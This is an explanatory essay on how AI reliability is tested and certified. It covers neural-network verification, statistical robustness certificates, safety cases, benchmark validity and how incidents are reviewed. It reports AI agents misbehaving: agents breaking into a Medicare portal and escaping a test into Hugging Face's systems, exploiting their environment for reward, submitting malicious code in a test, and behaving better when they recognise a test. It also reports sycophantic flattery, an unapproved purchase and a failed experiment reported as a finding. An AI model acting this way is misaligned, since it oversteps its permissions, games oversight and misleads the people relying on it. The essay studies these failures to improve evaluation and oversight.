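Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody will test. Its best-known success with neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has about 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input, describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. As Levy and Perl recount, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a tool could check such a network against exact safety rules. One rule is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

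A neuron in this kind of network adds up its inputs and outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verification tool can therefore work out limits on each neuron's output. Suppose a toy network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the tool has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

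Neither neuron can output more than 1, so the tool first estimates that the sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The tool then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. This proves the limit for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

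Every split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of this work by discarding whole groups of cases that are clearly safe, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the problems that current verification tools attempt. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track included ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters and image classifiers with several million. Its largest networks had up to 68 million parameters but took only two to five inputs. An image classifier with 138 million parameters was in a secondary track because fewer than half the teams voted to include it in the main one. Levy and Perl put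 the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That looks too low for narrow questions like these, although the tools didn't necessarily solve every task they attempted.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The team that supplied the competition's image-classifying transformers deliberately kept them small, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Large language models have billions of parameters, so nobody can yet prove much about how a whole model behaves.

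More capable proof tools would not remove every difficulty. Many proofs concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. If a network mistakes a lorry for a bridge, a tool could prove that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. A proof about ACAS Xu also doesn't help if a faulty sensor gives the network the wrong distance. Proofs also require the desired behaviour to be written as a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for "a refund this customer deserves".

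For a refund agent, formal verification is more useful on the ordinary software around the model than on the model itself. A programmer can specify exactly that the software must block every payment above $500, and a proof that it does so holds whatever the model does, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for networks too large for proofs. An authority first sets a maximum failure rate and a range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then estimates the system's failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if the upper bound on that rate does not exceed the authority's maximum. The tools need only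 the network's inputs and outputs, so an outside body could repeat the test without seeing how the network works.

RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021) introduced in *RoMA*, estimates how often random disturbances would make a network misclassify one particular input:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many randomly altered copies.
2. For every copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer.
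3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to win.

Suppose a model tested on 1,000 altered photographs gives wrong answers an average confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and chooses a wrong answer when its confidence reaches 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so if the confidences are normally distributed, they would exceed it about once in 3.5 million times. A count of 1,000 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330.

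Almost all the improvement comes from assuming that the bell curve continues far beyond the observed scores. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 triggers a different kind of mistake. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, so the scores could look normal even though the real failure rate is about 350 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

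gRoMA repeats this procedure for many inputs in a category and averages the results. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried it on an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 pictures from each of ten categories. Robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. But they allowed an error of five percentage points, so the result for aeroplanes supports a guarantee of only about 95%. Their calculation of the chance of a larger error also assumed a normal distribution.

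The procedure also skips any picture that the network misclassifies before anyone alters it. This classifier misclassified about 6.3% of its test pictures, and none of those mistakes lowers its robustness score. Levy and Perl's example likewise starts from correctly classified images. An authority that used their certificate would therefore need a separate limit on errors on unaltered images.

### How well the estimates match exact counts

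Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, which divides the range of possible inputs into safe and unsafe regions and measures the unsafe share. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figures. This is good agreement for networks that failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. It is much weaker evidence that RoMA can measure rare failures, since an error of one percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of one in a billion. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate for four of the six networks.

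In this study, Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks, although Levy and Perl use ACAS Xu as an example of a network small enough for an exact count. RoMA produced robustness scores of 97% to 99% for the five networks in under 16 minutes each, but there were no exact figures to check those scores against.

The researchers also tested two versions of BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, on judging whether film reviews were positive. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they changed single letters to imitate typos, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the results from trying every possible single-letter change, but the method's formal guarantee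 no longer applied.

When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the range of disturbances until they are, or trying every possible input. Narrowing the range can leave out conditions that matter. For example, a certificate that covers only swapped words is of limited use to a retailer whose customers make typing errors. Trying every input is feasible for single-letter changes in short sentences, but not for most uses of a large model.

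### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake that must fail no more than once per billion hours, the limit that aviation applies to a catastrophic failure condition. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples this would take at 99% confidence. The inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1, the required number of samples is

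n = ln(1/α) / (2t²),

where t is the permitted error and α is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million samples a second would need about 73,000 years.

The ordinary rule for trials without a failure would require about 4.6 billion trials, 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires so many because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. A developer could reduce the number by assuming that the values vary over a much narrower range, as in the gRoMA experiment, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and may prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

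The units don't match either, because the target is a rate per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a brake may still work if the network misreads one of them. Levy and Perl divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches and sensor noise, weighted by how often drivers encounter them, but someone would still have to work out how misread pictures lead to missed braking.

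They describe the braking example as a proof of concept. It explains how certification would proceed but gives no measured failure rate, and they say full validation would require a real deployed system. The scheme is therefore a long way from certifying an actual brake. Its first stage is more practical, because an authority can publish a failure rate and a range of conditions in advance even if the developer then uses ordinary tests.

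### The structure of a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Industries from aviation to health care have since adopted it. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one.

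For the retailer's refund agent, the main claim might be that it is safe to let the agent pay ordinary English-language refunds without approval. The supporting claims could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong amount on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | Next month's requests will resemble last month's | 3,000 requests, drawn at random from last month, without a wrong payment |
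| No refund exceeds $500 | Every payment goes through software that blocks larger ones | A proof or an independent review of that software |
| The retailer will notice if the agent gets worse | More errors would show up in a regular sample | Records of weekly checks by clerks |

If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, the first two claims together imply that overpayments will lose at most $500 a day on average. Neither the test nor the proof shows this alone. A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes the middle column, which gives the reasons to expect the evidence to apply to next month's customers.

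The format doesn't make weak evidence stronger or determine how much risk is acceptable. The retailer still has to decide whether it can afford to lose $500 a day.

### Safety cases in vehicle approval

Regulators have gone furthest in using safety cases for driverless vehicles. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case and lists the subjects it must cover, but sets no maximum failure rate. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take a similar approach.

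*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must specify the roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which the vehicle will drive itself, and use simulations, track tests and road tests to argue that it poses no "unreasonable risk". The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after sale. Authorities can ask for more tests if they doubt the evidence.

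Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a driverless vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. But the draft that Sidley reviewed gave no figure for this or any other aspect of performance. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

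This flexibility is reasonable given how many miles a manufacturer would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate before release, but it also means that two authorities could disagree about the same vehicle. The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements, one of which has 62 parties and provides for mutual recognition. Vehicles produced in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One lenient authority could weaken the standard for many countries.

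The version with mutual recognition is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under the other agreement, which lets each country decide whether to adopt them. Sidley expects the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas in the EU an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

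### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken an interest in safety cases since 2024, mainly to assess catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. None of these arguments shows that a model does ordinary work reliably.

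Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that frontier developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Developers tend to write the case after training and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine maker starts much earlier and argues mainly from design decisions that reduce the chance of harm, with tests such as firing birds at the engine providing only part of the evidence.

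The main claim in one sketch of a safety case is that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. The sketch covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's, and help with weapons of mass destruction. For both dangers, the developer would need evidence from training, release and later monitoring. The sketch mentions a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to reduce a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A safety case would have to record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

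It is hard to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable if nobody has defined "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The study assessed written commitments, so companies may have more precise internal limits, but an outsider can't check a safety case against a limit the company keeps private. Levy and Perl's rule of setting the failure rate first would help here, even without their statistics.

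### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Whoever writes a safety case knows its conclusion from the start. A developer that wants to release a system will naturally look for evidence that it is safe and for reasons to dismiss evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and wanted developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality for approving a decision already made.

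Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the beginning of development, when the results can still change the design. This helps, but a company that has spent a year building a system will still want to release it. Some researchers have proposed that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

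A better way to address bias is to make reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types, all of which could apply to the retailer's case. A payment log with five wrong refunds in 1,000 requests would rebut the claim about the error rate. If the clerks had approved test payments without reading them, that would undermine the evidence. If last month's sample contained no Christmas returns, that omission would undercut the argument that next month's requests will be similar, even if every test result was correct.

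A reviewer might also notice that the agent could split a $2,000 refund into four payments of $500. The software would still block every payment above the limit, so the proof would remain valid, but the retailer could lose more than $500 on one request. Testing might miss this if no sampled customer asked for such a large refund.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for AI agents at a company called RobotCorp, with a table of defeaters, some marked as open. One open defeater is that two claims depend on the same indirect method of evaluation, so a flaw in that method would weaken both. Such a table makes it harder for a developer to hide a gap behind a confident conclusion, if the reviewer is free to add to it. More evidence can resolve many defeaters, but not all. Another open one is that employees may change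 their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agents, which RobotCorp could find out only by watching them at work.

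## Do results before release predict behaviour in use?

Suppose the retailer's refund agent handles 3,000 test requests without a wrong payment, then pays the wrong amount on one request in 100 during its first month of use. An agent with that error rate would have almost no chance of passing the test, so luck can't explain the difference. It is more likely that customers are sending requests unlike those in the test, that the agent is running with different tools or settings, that the supplier has updated the model, or that the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

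All four concern what Mukundan and colleagues call external validity, which is whether evidence still holds for the people, circumstances, periods and workflows of actual use. Their example is software that detects eye disease in diabetic patients from photographs of the retina. Its good results on past photographs support using it for that task. Using it to decide who needs treatment at a particular clinic would require more evidence, because the patients and image quality may differ.

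The retailer needs to know which explanation applies, because each needs a different fix. Collecting more realistic requests won't help if the supplier changed the model.

### Different tasks

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the output against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra met 65% of that standard on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable, and no model fully met it on any task.

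A month earlier, the previous versions had been just as close on the index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But that time Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found no difference at work, with both models at 65%. The 17-point figure is imprecise, because the October tasks fell into only five categories and a single organisation set the standard. Still, an employer who chose a model by its index score in November would have had no warning of the difference.

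A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 points to 167. Epoch's own tasks are no better as a guide to every field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. A retailer can't infer much from either ranking about how a model will handle refunds.

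Benchmark results can differ from behaviour in use partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and models tend to do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that gives the agent a finished experiment would not reveal this mistake.

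The Remote Labor Index is a more realistic test, in which agents attempt real freelance projects and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks were too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

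The retailer can do better by testing on its own past requests, but the mix of requests can change. Suppose the agent mishandles one in 2,000 simple refunds and one in 50 refunds on discounted orders. If 2% of the test requests involve discounts, the agent's overall failure rate is about 0.09%, just inside the limit of one in 1,000. If discounted orders rise to 20% of requests during a December sale, the failure rate rises to 0.44%, although the agent hasn't changed.

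A retailer that measured the two rates separately could have predicted this and sent discounted orders to a clerk during the sale. A reliability claim is therefore much more useful when it is broken down by type of request, although each type then needs its own sample.

### A different surrounding system

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives agents unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation runs models through a harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

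GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one.

The harness can change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, nearly nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness, Astra leads 100% to 97.7%.

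A tester also cannot measure each setting separately and add up the effects. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum improved its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter, because the score was already above 98%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off.

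Results from different setups are easy to confuse. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but much of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the change of harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect from preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its long conversations.

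Each score measures a model and a harness together, so neither is the model's real score. A company that builds its agent with OpenAI's recommended settings may get performance closer to the higher score, while one whose software discards the model's earlier reasoning may get closer to the lower one.

A certificate should therefore name the whole system, including the model version, the harness, the settings, the instructions, the tools and what the agent may do with them. No score for the model behind Replit's agent would have shown that the agent could reach a live database. Naming the whole system makes a certificate narrower and testing more expensive. Stoica rightly objects that nobody can test every combination of tools, but a retailer can test the few combinations it uses and treat any other as uncertified.

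### An update that passed its tests

A certificate for a particular version of a model no longer applies once the supplier changes the model, sometimes without the customer knowing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

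OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. While the update was live, someone who had carefully checked ChatGPT's advice in March therefore had good evidence about a version they were no longer using.

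OpenAI itself had tested the new version, and the results were mostly encouraging:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their instructions didn't specifically mention sycophancy.
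- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the experts' unease, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

In the A/B test, real users sent real requests to the version that OpenAI was about to release, so the test had none of the usual weaknesses of a laboratory test. It failed because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would do well on such a test.

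Early stages of a release can give false reassurance if the authority watches the wrong measure. A plan like the FDA's for device updates wouldn't have helped unless the agreed tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination, which is a good reason to test the finished version as well as its parts.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase before some launches for users who want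 to give feedback.

This commitment made reliability a binding condition for launch at OpenAI, at least on paper, but set no permitted failure rate. OpenAI said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results were good. This flexibility is sensible, since the April update would have met purely numerical thresholds. But the company still decides how much weight to give testers' impressions, and in April it launched despite their concerns. A stronger rule would require a senior person outside the product team to respond to such concerns in writing before the launch.

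### Models that recognise tests

A test may also mislead because the model can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human judges. Current models may well be better at this than the 2025 models studied.

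Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario but more often said they were being tested. Their better conduct could come from better training or from recognising the test, and the attack rate alone doesn't show which. The institute also ran replays in which it told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate didn't fall.

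A rough calculation shows how much recognition could weaken a test. Suppose the agent completes n trials without a failure and recognises a share r of them. If the recognised trials provide no evidence at all, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − r)).

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 if the agent recognises none of them as tests, about one in 700 if it recognises 30%, and one in 100 if it recognises 90%. A larger test can therefore make up for moderate recognition, but near-total recognition makes the test almost useless.

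This assumes that the agent is no more likely to recognise a trial as a test if it would have exposed a failure than any other trial. That could easily be wrong, because scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave often look contrived. The value of r is also uncertain, because counting the cases in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum.

Whether an agent recognises a test matters much less for ordinary mistakes. An agent that can't read a blurred receipt still can't read it when it suspects a test, though it may take more care with the parts of the task it can do. The problem is most serious for failures that involve a choice, such as cheating, ignoring a restriction or misreporting what the agent did. To check for these, a retailer can replay real past requests in a copy of its system, which leaves fewer signs of a test than invented requests would. It can also check a random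 sample of the agent's live work. If the agent breaks rules noticeably more often there than in testing, the test results were too favourable, whatever the cause.

### Predictions checked against later use

The best evidence on whether tests predict performance in use comes from comparing a developer's figures with later results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) made this comparison for Epic Systems software that warns hospital staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned a higher risk to the patient with sepsis 76% to 83% of the time by Epic's figures, but only 63% of the time among 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model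 missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic's figures would therefore have been a poor basis for buying the software. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, and a hospital could have found that difference by asking how the developer counted cases. The study covers one hospital and one product, so it can't show how large such gaps usually are. It shows that a hospital can measure the gap from its own records, which it could do before staff rely on any alerts.

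Recalls of medical devices provide broader but less direct evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined whether recalls of FDA-cleared devices were associated with a lack of clinical validation, meaning evidence from tests on patients or their data, and with the manufacturer being publicly traded. As the title indicates, recalls often came early and were associated with gaps in validation.

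Another study from 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 43 recalls among 903 AI devices, half of which came within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of clinical performance, but that share means little without a comparison with devices that stayed on sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a cohort study from June 2026, made that comparison and found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the most significant factors associated with a higher risk of recall in its statistical model.

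These findings make it more plausible that testing before release prevents trouble later, but they don't prove it. Careful manufacturers may both run clinical studies and write better software, in which case requiring studies from careless ones would help less than the association suggests. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because a fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it, and a popular device has more users who could notice. That might be one reason to consider whether the manufacturer is publicly traded.

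The recall studies compare devices that have a study with devices that lack one, so they also can't show whether a device with a tested error rate of 2% has the same error rate in hospitals. Many devices have few test results to compare with their performance in use. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing product, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts the number tested for their effect on patients at three.

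There is even less evidence about AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their reliability measures would have caught three known failures. The first two are the deletion by Replit's agent and the New York City chatbot's contradictory advice to journalists. In the third, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

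Repeating the same question to the chatbot would have exposed its inconsistency, and a check for broken rules could have caught an unapproved purchase if a tester had included a shopping task. But the researchers made this argument after the failures were public. They didn't score the three systems before release and predict what would go wrong. We also can't tell from three failures how many agents with equally poor scores have worked without serious trouble. A measure that flags every agent would catch all three failures, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which agents to release.

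For a fair test, researchers could measure 50 agents before release, publish the scores, and then count failures per 10,000 tasks over the following year. If the agents with low scores failed more often than others doing similar work, the scores would have some predictive value. Companies would have to share their logs, including those for sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Utah's pilots could show, on a smaller scale, whether results before release predict behaviour in use. If physicians' agreement with Legion Health's renewal system fell from 99% in the supervised stage to 96% in the next stage, the state would learn that the supervised results had been too optimistic.

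A buyer can ask for the same record in a contract. Before each new version goes live, the vendor states the failure rate it expects, and after three months the buyer reports the rate it found. If the vendor predicted one wrong payment in 1,000 and the buyer found three, the estimate was too low by a factor of three. After several versions, the buyer would know roughly how much to adjust that vendor's next estimate.

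## Does review after the fact come in time and lead to change?

A buyer who checks a vendor's predicted failure rate after three months of use can count only the failures that someone noticed. To prevent a repeat, people must notice the failure, report it promptly, explain it correctly, and make an effective change. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

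In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of misbehaving agents that give enough dates to check the timing of each step. Many of these agents were in training or under test, so a requirement that applied only at release wouldn't have covered them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what such a requirement would have prevented, though they are good evidence of how well review works.

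### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

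| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Australian officials therefore added nine days to the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it.

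A legal reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only partly, because such deadlines usually start only when the company becomes aware of an incident, and more than half the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. A 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by two weeks, to the 69th day after the breach. Even a 72-hour limit would have left the government uninformed for 57 days.

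OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Without the July breach, the earlier one might have stayed hidden for much longer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained the remaining delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company can have a good reason to check its facts before it reports, but the agency needed very few facts to start repairing its portal.

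OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

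The government's response will take longer. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement to give rapid notice when a frontier model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted an inquiry's recommendation to consider changing the criminal law, because it wasn't clear that the breach had broken any existing law. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the legal change will come at least six months after the breach.

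### OpenAI's other published cases

The July breach that prompted OpenAI's search occurred when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI published six further cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the last four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

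In one case, OpenAI seems to have detected a problem before disclosing it. Its agents began writing pages to a public wiki on 24 May, and a moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the pages. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network, who browsed the site as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day. Someone at OpenAI had probably noticed by then, but according to CTech, the company discussed the case publicly only after outsiders had reported it.

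OpenAI said it had historically treated such misbehaviour as a research question rather than a security problem, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. It has since set up an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This addresses the delay in the wiki case, where the difficulty was deciding who needed to know, but it would not by itself have uncovered the Medicare breach.

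In a fuller explanation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded after doing so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as evidence that training may have reinforced the behaviour. An outside investigator with only the server logs could not have found this cause. The explanation also suggests a specific repair, which is to stop rewarding agents that succeed by unintended means.

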